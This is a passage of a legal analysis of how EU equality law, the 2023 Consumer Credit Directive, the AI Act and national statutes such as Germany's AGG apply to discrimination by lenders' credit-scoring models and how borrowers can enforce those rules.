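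Article 6 also protects disabled applicants. Suppose a bank counts only wages as income and refuses a man who lives on a disability pension. The pension may be more secure than most jobs, so the bank would struggle to find an objective reason for ignoring it. Unlike Directive 2000/78, which requires employers to make adjustments for disabled staff, Article 6 does not expressly require lenders to adapt their services to disabled customers.

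Under Article 6, an applicant who gets a lower score because she writes in a foreign language no longer has to present her case as ethnic discrimination. A bank can reasonably require her to understand the contract she signs, but that does not justify treating her language as a sign that she will default. Article 6 would also cover all four factors that counted against the Finnish-speaking man in the Svea Ekonomi case.

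Article 6 also protects non-EU citizens from nationality discrimination, whereas Article 21(2) of the Charter generally does not. A Moroccan who lives legally in Luxembourg can complain if a lender turns her down for not being an EU citizen. The lender may have good reason to ask whether her residence permit will last as long as the loan, but refusing all foreigners would be much harder to defend.

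"Place of residence" could mean the country or the street where someone lives. The directive aims to make borrowing across borders easier, which suggests the country. But Article 6 does not limit the phrase to countries, and the preamble adds that lenders need not serve "areas in which they do not conduct business", which could refer to regions as well as countries. If the phrase also covers the street, a postcode is itself a protected ground, and a borrower would not have to show that it is a proxy for ethnic origin. The narrower reading seems more likely to succeed, given the directive's purpose, but a lender that relies heavily on postcodes is taking a risk.

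Article 6 may also have adopted Article 21's open list of grounds. Kaltoft failed to establish obesity as a ground partly because no EU employment rule covered it. Article 6, however, is an EU rule that refers to "any ground" in Article 21. If courts accept this reading, Article 6 will work much like the mixed system that combines a wide list of grounds with a general defence. Android users could then ask a lender to justify giving them lower scores. Judges may still prefer to add only grounds that resemble the listed ones.

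### Does Article 6 cover indirect discrimination?

The equality directives define direct and indirect discrimination separately. Article 6 defines neither, so a bank could argue that the article covers only conditions that refer to a protected ground. On that reading, a rule that applicants must have lived at an address in the country for five years would be lawful, even though it excludes far more foreigners than citizens.

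This argument is probably wrong. The CJEU has long held that a ban on nationality discrimination extends to neutral criteria with the same result. In *Sotgiu* (1974), the German post office paid an Italian employee a lower allowance because he had lived abroad when it hired him, and the court held that this could be disguised nationality discrimination. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the court did not limit its review of passenger screening to criteria that name a protected characteristic. It would be odd if the same prohibition were narrower for loans. A narrower rule would also be very easy to avoid, since a model can usually replace a missing input with others that correlate with it.

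The bank's better argument is that the legislature knew how to define indirect discrimination and chose not to. Even if that argument fails, a court would have to take the test from the equality directives, including its comparison of groups and its lack of a numerical threshold.

### What "objective criteria" can excuse

Suppose a lender deducts points from everyone over 70 because its data show that they default slightly more often. This is direct age discrimination, and the lender would call its data an objective criterion.

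On a broad reading of Article 6, the lender wins if its data are good enough, because the second paragraph applies to the whole of the first, with no exception for direct discrimination. On a narrow reading, objective criteria, such as income or existing debts, must be unrelated to the protected ground, so the lender loses however good its data are. The narrow reading fits the equality directives' approach to direct discrimination and Kokott's objection to substitute criteria.

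Whether Article 6 can excuse direct discrimination may depend on the ground. A lender cannot use it to excuse direct discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin, because Directives 2004/113 and 2000/43 still apply and allow no such defence. After *Test-Achats*, the CJEU is also unlikely to read Article 6 as permanently allowing lenders to score people by sex. The court has been more willing to accept differences based on age, so a lender might succeed if it could show that the age limit was proportionate and that the applicant's own finances were not enough to judge creditworthiness. Article 6 lacks the conditions that the proposed horizontal directive sets for using age in financial services, although a court could read them into the words "duly justified".

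A bank that offers a 75-year-old a shorter repayment period is offering "different conditions of access", but a bank that rejects everyone over 75 is arguably offering no access at all. Even if a court did not accept this distinction, a flat refusal would be harder to justify as proportionate than a shorter repayment period.

The words "duly justified" suggest that the lender must provide the justification. But the directive has no rule on the burden of proof for the earlier step of showing unequal treatment, which falls to the borrower. A borrower who alleges sex discrimination can rely on the shared burden of proof in Directive 2004/113, while one who alleges age discrimination may have to prove it under ordinary national rules, unless the country's equality statute is more favourable to claimants.

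### Can a lender discriminate on grounds of property?

Article 6 does not expressly exempt property, so its first paragraph alone would forbid a bank from preferring applicants with savings. The exception for objective criteria solves most of this problem. The directive requires lenders to check whether a person can repay, and Article 18 lists financial assets among the information they may use for this. A condition that measures ability to repay is therefore justified in principle.

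The property ground still has some use. Suppose two applicants each earn €2,500 a month, pay €1,000 in rent and want to borrow €3,000 over two years, but one has €20,000 in savings and the other has none. The lender can reasonably charge the first applicant less, because her savings would cover the debt if she lost her job. But if it refuses the second outright, even though repayments of around €135 a month fit easily into her budget, it has made wealth itself a condition of borrowing. To justify the refusal, it would need evidence that borrowers like her are a bad risk at any reasonable price.

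### What a lender may put into a credit assessment

Article 18 may change scoring models more than Article 6 does, because it regulates their inputs directly and the consumer does not have to show discrimination. Before lending, a creditor must assess whether the consumer can repay, using relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other "financial and economic circumstances", and must verify that information where appropriate. The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan, so a creditor can ask for more before a €40,000 car loan than before a €150 purchase in instalments.

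Income, rent, existing debts and late payments clearly qualify, but the lender must not rely on credit history alone. Taste in music and the time of day when someone exercises almost certainly do not, even if they help to predict default. A lender might defend using phone brand as evidence of a person's economic circumstances, since richer people tend to buy more expensive phones. But it can ask for a payslip instead, so the phone brand is hardly "necessary". The same objection applies to postcodes.

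The preamble makes creditors responsible for checking creditworthiness "individually". This is close to the Finnish tribunal's position in the Svea Ekonomi case. A model can still learn from past borrowers how much weight to give income or debts. The directive mainly limits which facts about the new applicant the model may use.

When assessing creditworthiness, lenders may not use social networks as a source or include special-category data. The second ban is hard to follow literally because lenders often need bank statements to verify expenses. After *OT*, even an ordinary statement may contain special-category data, since it can show donations to a church, union dues or payments to a clinic. A lender could total the payments and keep their descriptions out of the model, but Article 18 does not expressly allow even that.

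Article 19(5) separately forbids lenders to process special-category data from credit databases. According to the preamble, the ban exists because such data should not be used to assess creditworthiness. That leaves room for lenders to test for bias under Article 4a of the AI Act with special-category data from other sources.

Article 18 also limits how a lender can correct a disparity, because it allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. In the earlier example with a good and a bad risk class, the lender could equalise error rates only by accepting people with a 50 per cent risk of default. Article 18 would probably forbid those loans even if equality law permitted the correction. The lender can avoid this problem by choosing a different model, or inputs that measure the disadvantaged group's finances better.

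### Human intervention after an automated assessment

If an assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the creditor for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

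These rights apply more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 18 still requires a bank to explain an automated assessment when Article 22 does not apply because employees take part in the decision, as in Bunq's case. The duty also falls on the lender, so a bank cannot refuse to explain a score because only SCHUFA knows how it was calculated.

A bank that rejects an application must inform the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must tell her so, along with her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. If the rejection is based on a database search, the bank must also disclose the result, the database and the categories of data it took into account. These disclosures should make mistakes easier to find, but they include no figures on other applicants, so she cannot see whether the bank refuses people like her more often. A successful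 review does not guarantee her the loan either, because the preamble preserves the lender's freedom of contract even after a positive assessment.

### Loans outside the directive

The directive excludes mortgages and other loans for buying land or buildings. A mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out, and the one where age matters most to a lender. If a bank refuses a mortgage to a 58-year-old because of her age, or to a couple because of their religion, they still depend on national law for protection.

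The directive also excludes loans above €100,000, except unsecured ones for renovating a home. It doesn't cover pawn loans, cheap loans from an employer or leases without an option to buy. It now covers "buy now, pay later" services, in which a third party finances a purchase, but not sellers who themselves give customers up to 50 days to pay without interest, or up to 14 days for large online sellers.

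Article 6 does not apply when a bank tacitly lets a customer go beyond an agreed overdraft, though Article 18 does unless the member state decides otherwise. States can also disapply both articles for certain credit unions, and for new repayment terms that a lender offers to someone who is about to default. In a state that exempts those terms, a bank's software could offer them to younger debtors more often than to older ones without breaching Article 6.

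A consumer is someone acting outside their trade or profession, so a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van for work has no claim under the directive. Credit scores also affect people who never apply for credit. Continuing services paid for in instalments do not count as credit, so CK's phone contract would fall outside both articles.

### Late transposition

Member states had to adopt national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits*. The Austrian retail association confirmed the second date the day before in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (Handelsverband, 2026). Four days after it, Χαλδούπης (2026) reported in *Ενισχυμένη προστασία καταναλωτών στα δάνεια* that the new framework had taken effect.

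Most member states missed the first deadline. On 30 January 2026, the Commission gave more than 20 countries two months to notify it of their laws (MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026)). CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23, all the member states except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia. By 1 October, 16 had still not notified full transposition, and the Commission gave them another two months, after which it could take them to the CJEU and ask for financial penalties (Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026)). Belgium and Germany were among the 23 but not the 16.

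The start was uneven across Austria, France and Spain. Austria passed a new consumer credit act, and it too was off the Commission's list by October. French rules were due to change on 20 November (Louanchi, *Crédit à la consommation*, 2026), but in October the Commission still counted France's transposition as incomplete. Spain's new safeguards for borrowers were not in force in early October (Qué!, *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo*, 2026).

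Where in its law a state implements Article 6 also matters. If it copies the article into its consumer credit act, a borrower gets the same vague wording and perhaps no rule on the burden of proof. If it extends its equality statute to lending on all the Charter's grounds, the borrower can use that statute's existing definitions and procedures. Both approaches could satisfy the directive, so two borrowers with the same complaint about the same model might have very different chances of success.

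Member states might not be allowed to go further than Article 6. The equality directives set a minimum, but the credit directive forbids national rules that diverge from its harmonised provisions. If a state banned all use of age in lending, a lender could argue that the state had unlawfully removed the exception for objective criteria. The state could reply that Article 6 leaves the meaning of discrimination to other laws. The text does not rule out that a country would have to weaken its own equality statute, though that would be a strange result for a directive that invokes the Charter.

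### Who can enforce Article 6?

Article 6 binds member states, so a borrower cannot normally rely on it alone against a private bank. She has to sue under the national law that transposes it, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. If her country has no such law, she can try to rely on Article 21 of the Charter itself, as in *Egenberger*. Article 6 removes the main obstacle to that argument, because an EU rule now governs discrimination in lending. The argument is more likely to succeed for discrimination based on age or religion, the grounds in the leading cases, than for language or property. She could also seek damages from the state for failing to transpose the directive.

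The directive does not require states to compensate a borrower who suffers discrimination. The preamble mentions compensation only as an option. States must, however, provide effective penalties and an out-of-court procedure for disputes, which should also cover complaints about credit assessments.

Each state chooses the authority that enforces the directive. The authority must be a financial supervisor or another body that national law requires to cooperate with one. An equality body could qualify, but the directive does not mention equality bodies, and a state may find it simpler to appoint the authority that already supervises consumer credit. That authority can investigate lenders, and Article 18 requires them to document their assessment procedures and the information they used. But it may have little experience of discrimination cases. If a model's inputs all look financial, the authority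 would have to know to ask for approval rates by age or nationality.

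## What the AI Act adds to equality law

Equality law applies to a lender's refusal after it has been made, whereas the AI Act regulates the scoring system, mostly through duties that apply before the lender uses it on anyone. Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes its purpose as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act works much like the EU's safety rules for toys or lifts, which require a company to follow a set procedure and keep records before it sells the product.

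A lender can comply with either the AI Act or equality law while breaching the other. Suppose a bank checks its training data carefully and finds no problem, but still refuses one ethnic group far more often than another without a good enough reason. That bank may have complied with the Act and still discriminated. If a second bank checks nothing but its model happens to treat every group alike, it has breached the Act, though no applicant has a discrimination claim against it.

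### Which credit models are high-risk

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, most of which it identifies by their intended use. These include systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score (Annex III, point 5(b)). Some providers can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that their system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it will apply to hardly any credit model.

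Point 5(b) covers people whom the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive leaves out, such as a home buyer who needs a mortgage, the self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van, and CK with her phone contract. But a simple scorecard may not count as an AI system, whereas equality law applies whether the lender uses a neural network or a scorecard, or a bank manager decides.

Point 5(b) makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret this exception narrowly. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, it applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. Anti-money-laundering software is normally outside the high-risk list too, unless the company also intends it for assessing creditworthiness. The software that flagged the Bunq customer's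 transaction would therefore probably not be high-risk. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission describes their examples as non-exhaustive.

Even a narrow exception can leave a gap. Suppose an online lender runs every application through a fraud filter and scores only those that pass. If the filter wrongly stops many applicants with foreign identity documents, they are refused loans, but the Act does not require the lender to check the filter for bias. Equality law still covers these refusals, although *Jyske Finans* suggests that a claim based on country of birth alone would fail.

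### Checking the data for bias

Article 10 of the AI Act binds the provider of a high-risk system, which is the bank if it builds its own model. The provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

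Article 10's examination for bias matters most where a system's outputs "influence inputs for future operations". In lending, for example, the applicants one model refuses leave no repayment data for the next. Article 10 also refers to fundamental rights, which makes it wider than the equality directives. A provider cannot ignore a bias against older people or speakers of a minority language just because no equality directive covers them in lending.

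Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure or a maximum disparity. It concerns data, but the disparity applicants experience depends partly on the bank's cut-off, which a supplier may not know when it checks its data.

The provider of a credit model also assesses its own compliance. Biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

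### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires the deployer, in this case the bank, to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights, which could reveal problems the supplier misses. Most private companies have no such duty, but *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that it applies to those that use high-risk systems to assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices.

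Before first using the system, the bank must describe how and how often it will use it, which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The bank must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national authority that enforces the Act. It does not have to publish them, and Article 27 does not forbid it to use the system if the risk is high.

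Article 27 also does not explain how to measure a risk to a right. A May 2026 method from the Commission's research directorate, written by the expert Alessandro Mantelero, offers one way to do so. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that it rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to remedy. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights. This is sensible, because averaging would let a bank offset a very high risk of discrimination with low risks to privacy and consumer protection.

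The method is ethics advice for researchers who want EU funding, and it "does not constitute official EU guidance". Banks do not have to follow it, although its annex mentions credit scoring. Its warning about the data protection impact assessments that companies already carry out under the GDPR also applies to banks. Mantelero finds that these assessments pay limited attention to rights other than data protection and make the reasoning about those rights hard to follow.

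The omnibus makes it easier to reuse data protection assessments. Where one already meets a duty in Article 27, the bank may refer to it or copy the relevant parts into its fundamental rights impact assessment. This saves work, but the result could cover data security at length and barely address discrimination. The Commission's AI Office has to write a template questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment. If the template required approval rates by sex and age, which banks can usually calculate, it would do more for equality than the general wording of Article 27.

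The penalties are also uneven. A provider that breaches Article 10 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act does not apply this fine to breaches of Article 27, so each member state decides how to penalise a bank that skips the assessment.

### Complaints and explanations

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. A campaign group such as Global Witness could therefore complain about a lender without first finding a rejected applicant. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to decide whether a rejected applicant should have received the loan, and the Act gives applicants no compensation.

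Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes Article 86.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when employees take part in the decision. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so borrowers who can demand an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive will seldom need it. Article 86 will matter more for mortgages and business loans.

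It is unclear how Article 86 applies when a bank relies on a credit agency's score. The agency is probably the deployer because it runs the system, but the bank makes the decision. If neither company does both, the applicant may have nobody to ask for an explanation. The CJEU dealt with a similar problem in OQ's case by treating the score itself as a decision, and it could do the same here.

### Article 77 and the equality bodies

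Article 77 gives powers to national bodies that supervise or enforce fundamental rights, expressly including the right to non-discrimination. It may help victims of discrimination more than the Act's other articles, because these bodies could use their powers to obtain group figures that a rejected applicant cannot. Each member state had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* compares the old and new wording and shows how the omnibus changed these powers. Previously, an equality body could have demanded documents from the company and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it has to ask the authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary, without undue delay. Access is also wider, because the new wording covers "any information or documentation" under the Act and no longer mentions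 only high-risk systems. Equality bodies keep any power that other laws give them to question a company directly.

If the body cannot tell from the documents whether someone has breached fundamental rights law, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. To test for direct sex discrimination, the testers could rerun applications with the applicant's sex changed. Testing for indirect ethnic discrimination is harder because the testers need to know applicants' ethnic origin, and Article 4a stops a bank from passing on the ethnic data it holds for its own bias tests. The bank could still give them its approval rates for each group.

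For a bank, the market surveillance authority is normally the financial supervisor. The omnibus gives the AI Office control over many systems built on general-purpose models, but financial supervisors keep control over those of financial institutions. A financial supervisor already inspects banks and understands credit models, but its main concern is usually whether borrowers will repay. A model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one ethnic group does not endanger the bank. An equality body can make the supervisor check for such refusals.

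A credit agency may not be a regulated financial institution, in which case a different authority from the bank's would be responsible for it. To investigate one refusal of credit, an equality body might then have to ask one authority about the score and another about the bank's use of it. The body must also keep what it obtains confidential, so it may be unable to pass the documents to the applicant. This is a serious limit in countries where applicants have to bring the case themselves.

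### What applies before December 2027

The omnibus postponed the duties for credit scoring because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act and the omnibus itself give these dates:

| Part of the Act | Effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans some social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 4a | Permits the use of special-category data to test for bias | 27 July 2026 |
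| Articles 77, 85 and 86 | Access for equality bodies, complaints, explanations | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 10 and 27 | Data checks and impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |

Articles 77, 85 and 86 apply from August 2026, but the postponement of other rules limits their effect. The article that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is among the postponed rules, so a bank can argue that nobody yet has a right to an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that the legislature postponed three sections of the Act but not Article 86, though the bank probably has the better argument. An equality body that uses Article 77 now will also find few documents, because the main duties to produce them do not apply yet.

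Many models will remain exempt from the duties even after December 2027. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a model in November 2027 could keep using it without an impact assessment, and its supplier could keep selling the same model to other banks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. It is unclear whether refitting a model's weights on new loans counts as a significant change in design. If it does not, a bank could keep updating an old model for years without the duties applying.

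Until the new duties apply, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on national equality law, the rules that transpose the Consumer Credit Directive, and the GDPR. The ban on social scoring, which already applies, adds a little protection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover credit scores based on relevant financial data, as long as they do not lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment or rely on data from unrelated social contexts. A lender that scores people by their friends or hobbies could therefore already risk breaching the ban.

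### Who decides what counts as bias?

The Act does not define discrimination. Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, so a developer has to work out what *Bilka* and *CHEZ* mean for a dataset. Technical standards are supposed to make this easier. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that it covers.

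The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, comes from a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (StandICT.eu, *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*). DIN, the German standards body, dates the English draft to November 2026 (*Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, 2026). The draft covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

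This wording fits equality law poorly. A higher refusal rate for one group can be unlawful even if the bank is content with the model because the loans are profitable. The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, so the standard need not depend entirely on what companies want. But a developer who starts from the bank's specification could easily overlook a disparity that the bank never thought to exclude.

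The draft standard on risk management leaves companies similar freedom. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. One lender might therefore accept a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates between groups, and another a gap of 25. *Standardised bias?* criticises the reliance on standards bodies on grounds of feasibility and legitimacy. Engineers can agree on how to calculate a disparity, but they have no democratic mandate to decide how much inequality a society should accept.

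The AI Act's lack of a numerical threshold for disparities is not a flaw in itself, since the CJEU has refused to set one for good reasons and every bank would probably treat a figure chosen by a technical committee as a target. The problem is that the Act leaves the first assessment to the company, and nobody may ever review it. In a discrimination case, a court decides whether a disparity needs a justification and whether the bank has provided one.

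Defenders of the Act can reply that it was never meant to replace equality law. Xenidis describes it as a complement to existing rules and quotes Commission guidelines on banned AI practices, which state that a use the Act allows can still be unlawful discrimination. According to the Act's preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws. These points answer the fear that companies could write their own definition of discrimination. They do less for an applicant who lacks the evidence to prove her claim, even though equality law applies to it in full.

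### Does compliance help a defendant?

A bank that has complied with the Act will probably cite its compliance in any discrimination case. This should make no difference to a claim of direct discrimination, because a bank cannot justify a lower score based on sex by documenting its system well. The presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard does not help the bank either, because it covers only the Act's requirements.

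Compliance with the AI Act is more useful to the bank against a claim of indirect discrimination, because the bank's records of its bias checks can help to show that its model was necessary. But if those records show that the bank rejected an almost equally accurate model with a much smaller disparity, the claimant can use them to dispute that necessity, with little need for expert evidence.

A certificate might still influence a judge who has never dealt with a scoring model and sees that the bank followed an official European standard. The claimant's lawyer should then ask which disparity the bank measured, for which groups, and who decided it was acceptable.

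If a bank failed to carry out an impact assessment required by the Act, a court could treat the breach as one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, much as *Meister* allows for a refusal to give information. The CJEU has not decided this point. The argument seems stronger when the missing document would have contained the figures the claimant needs than when the bank sent its assessment to the authority late.

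## How enforcement differs between member states

A borrower who can show that a bank's model discriminated against her may win compensation in one member state but lose in another because she complained ten weeks after the refusal and missed the deadline there. EU law requires every state to protect her but leaves most of the procedure, the compensation and the powers of equality bodies to national law.

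### What the equality directives leave open

The equality directives set minimum rules. They require sanctions to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but each state can choose between damages, fines and orders to stop discriminating. Directive 2004/113, the most specific for borrowers, requires real compensation for sex discrimination, with no upper limit fixed in advance. Directive 2000/43 mentions compensation for ethnic discrimination only as one possible sanction.

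The CJEU has rejected token sanctions. In *Von Colson* (1984), a German prison had refused to hire two women because of their sex, and national law seemed to entitle one of them only to her travel expenses of 7.20 marks. The CJEU held that if a state chooses compensation as its sanction, the compensation must be adequate to the damage. In *Asociația Accept* (2013), Romania's equality body had issued only a warning over homophobic statements about hiring a footballer, because the six-month period for imposing a fine had passed. The CJEU held that a purely symbolic sanction does not satisfy the employment directive.

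Paying the claimant does not necessarily end a discrimination case. A Swedish airline offered to pay a passenger who complained of ethnic discrimination in a security check, but denied that it had discriminated. Swedish procedure then prevented the court from examining whether it had. In *Braathens* (2021), the CJEU held that the passenger must be able to obtain a ruling on that question. A bank that offers to pay an applicant to avoid defending its model in public could likewise face a ruling on whether it discriminated.

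Individual compensation is still a weak deterrent when a model harms many people slightly. Suppose a lender charges a woman 12 per cent instead of 8 on a €10,000 loan over three years. She pays about €680 more in interest, too little to justify a lawsuit that needs an expert witness. If the lender overcharges 1,000 women this way, it collects about €680,000 more. It therefore matters a good deal whether an association or an equality body can sue on behalf of all of them.

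### Five national systems

The table shows the rules most likely to matter for a loan. Finland and Belgium have separate bodies for sex discrimination, so their columns describe the bodies responsible for ethnic origin and most other grounds.

| | Germany | Finland | Netherlands | France | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounds beyond the equality directives** | Religion, disability, age and sexual identity, but only in "mass business" | Age, language, health, opinion, any other personal characteristic, and more | Religion, political opinion, nationality, disability, sexual orientation and civil status, but not age | More than 20, including age, place of residence and economic vulnerability | Age, wealth, language, health, social origin and more |
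| **Who may bring a case** | The victim | The victim; before the tribunal, also the ombudsman and associations | Victims and associations | Victims and associations | Victims, associations and the equality body |
| **Time limit** | Two months to make the claim | Two years for compensation, one year in recruitment | Usually five years for damages | Usually five years in the civil courts | Usually five years for damages outside employment |
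| **What the equality body can do** | Advise and seek a settlement, but not decide or sue | Investigate and go to a tribunal, which makes binding decisions | Investigate, give non-binding judgments and sue | Investigate, make recommendations and submit observations to courts, but not sue | Handle complaints and sue, but not decide |
| **What a victim can obtain** | Damages, compensation for non-financial harm, an order to stop | A prohibition from the tribunal, compensation from a court | A finding from the institute, damages from a court | Damages; criminal penalties for intentional discrimination | A fixed sum or actual damages, an order to stop |

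Member states protect different grounds, which changes what a claimant has to prove. A French borrower whose address lowers her credit score can rely on place of residence as a ground, so she does not have to show that her postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin. A Belgian can challenge a requirement to have savings as discrimination based on wealth. The Dutch equality statutes cover age only in employment, so if a Dutch bank refuses a 58-year-old a loan because of her age, she has to rely on the rules that transpose the Consumer Credit Directive, which do not cover mortgages.

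French and Belgian law have long lists of protected grounds, but both let lenders justify treating applicants differently based on most of the additional grounds. Both therefore resemble the mixed system that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe.

National constitutions also list different grounds of discrimination, as Bart Custers found in *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy* (2023). The first article of the French constitution names only origin, race and religion. Portugal's equality clause also includes education, economic situation and social circumstances, while the Finnish and Dutch clauses end with an open category. These differences matter mainly for models that public authorities use, since constitutional rights generally bind the state first. A welfare claimant whom a model flags for being poor can cite economic situation as a listed ground in Portugal,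 but would have to argue from more general principles of equality in France.

The equality bodies also do quite different jobs. Finland separates the ombudsman, who helps victims and investigates, from the tribunal, which decides cases. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the tribunal issued a binding prohibition of a scoring practice, but it could not award the applicant compensation. He would have had to go to court for that.

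Belgium relies more on litigation. Its equality body brought the *Feryn* case in its own name, although nobody had identified a worker the garage-door firm had refused. This kind of action is well suited to challenging scoring models, because rejected applicants rarely know that a model treated them worse, but the body still needs evidence.

France also has criminal penalties of up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine, but they are hard to apply to decisions made by models because a prosecutor has to prove intent. A lender could be guilty if it chose postcodes to keep out an ethnic group. If its model picked out those postcodes without being instructed to, the lender probably could not be guilty unless it knew and kept using the model in order to exclude the group.

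### Is a German loan "mass business"?

Germany transposed all four equality directives in a single statute, the General Equal Treatment Act of 2006, known by its German initials, AGG. Its most important rule for loans is section 19, which protects some grounds more strongly than others.

Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) bans ethnic discrimination in all goods and services available to the public. Its ban on discrimination by sex, religion, disability, age or sexual identity covers private insurance, "mass business" and similar contracts in which the customer's identity matters little. Mass business means contracts that a company typically concludes in many cases, on comparable terms and without regard to the person, such as cinema ticket sales.

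A lender considers the individual applicant when it checks whether she can repay, so it can argue that a loan is not mass business. The Hamburg financial services research institute iff says in *Ältere Menschen am Finanzmarkt* (2024) that this must be assessed case by case because lending practices vary so much. It adds that anti-discrimination advisers could do this better than others, but usually know too few actual lending cases. An older applicant may therefore find nobody who can tell her whether the AGG applies to her.

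Automation should help her argument, as it does under the directives. Her case is strongest against a shop that uses software to approve the same instalment plan for everyone, and weakest against a bank whose manager negotiates the rate and collateral for a €300,000 loan. It would be odd to protect her less because a lender's model has 200 inputs, though the lender could argue that such a model assesses her more individually than any manager did. Those inputs are exactly what may put her at a disadvantage.

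Even if the loan is mass business, section 20 of the AGG allows differences in treatment based on sex, religion, disability, age or sexual identity if there is an objective reason. The 58-year-old could show that the AGG covers the loan and still lose if the lender had such a reason.

The European Commission has long objected to Germany's mass-business limit as applied to sex discrimination, because Directive 2004/113 contains no exception based on the number of contracts. It took formal action against Germany on 11 December 2015. The federal government's bill to amend the AGG, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), brought the proposed correction to parliament more than ten years later.

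The bill would ban sex discrimination in all contracts for publicly available goods and services that a company concludes "without regard to the person". It removes the requirement of many comparable cases, which matters for small providers such as a landlord with three flats. But a bank that checks creditworthiness could still argue that it never lends "without regard to the person". The directive uses similar words, and the better reading of it includes consumer loans, so German judges should interpret the new rule the same way. The bill could more simply have said that a credit check does not exempt a loan from the ban.

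The mass-business limit would remain for religion, disability, age and sexual identity. The German government explains that no directive requires more in this area. That is still accurate for mortgages and business loans, but for ordinary consumer loans it now seems hard to reconcile with Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive, which prohibits discrimination on all these grounds.

### Two months to complain

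Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), a claimant has two months to make her claim by telling the company what happened and that she considers it discrimination. She does not have to sue within that time. After two months, she can claim only if she missed the deadline through no fault of her own.

The CJEU examined the two-month limit in *Bulicke* (2010). A German company advertised for staff aged 18 to 35 and told a 41-year-old applicant by telephone that she was too old. She sued a little over two months later. The CJEU accepted that two months could be long enough, provided the period did not start before she knew of the discrimination and national law did not set more favourable rules for similar claims. It left the German court to decide whether the second condition was met.

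Ms Bulicke knew the reason for her rejection within days, but someone rejected by a model may not learn it for months. Suppose an online lender refuses a woman on 1 March and she asks for an explanation that day. Under the GDPR, the lender has one month to answer and can extend this by two more if the request is complex. The answer may therefore arrive on 1 June, a month after the AGG deadline if that deadline is counted from the refusal. On the reasoning in *Bulicke*, the period should start only when she learns enough to suspect discrimination, but relying on this is risky. It would be safer for her to send the lender a letter claiming discrimination before she has any evidence.

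The reform bill would extend the limit to four months. In the example, the woman would then have 30 days after the latest lawful answer to her request. That is a real improvement, although she would need a lawyer quickly. The German trade union confederation (DGB) considers four months too short in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf*, which contrasts the AGG's limits with ordinary limitation periods. The standard period in German civil law is three years.

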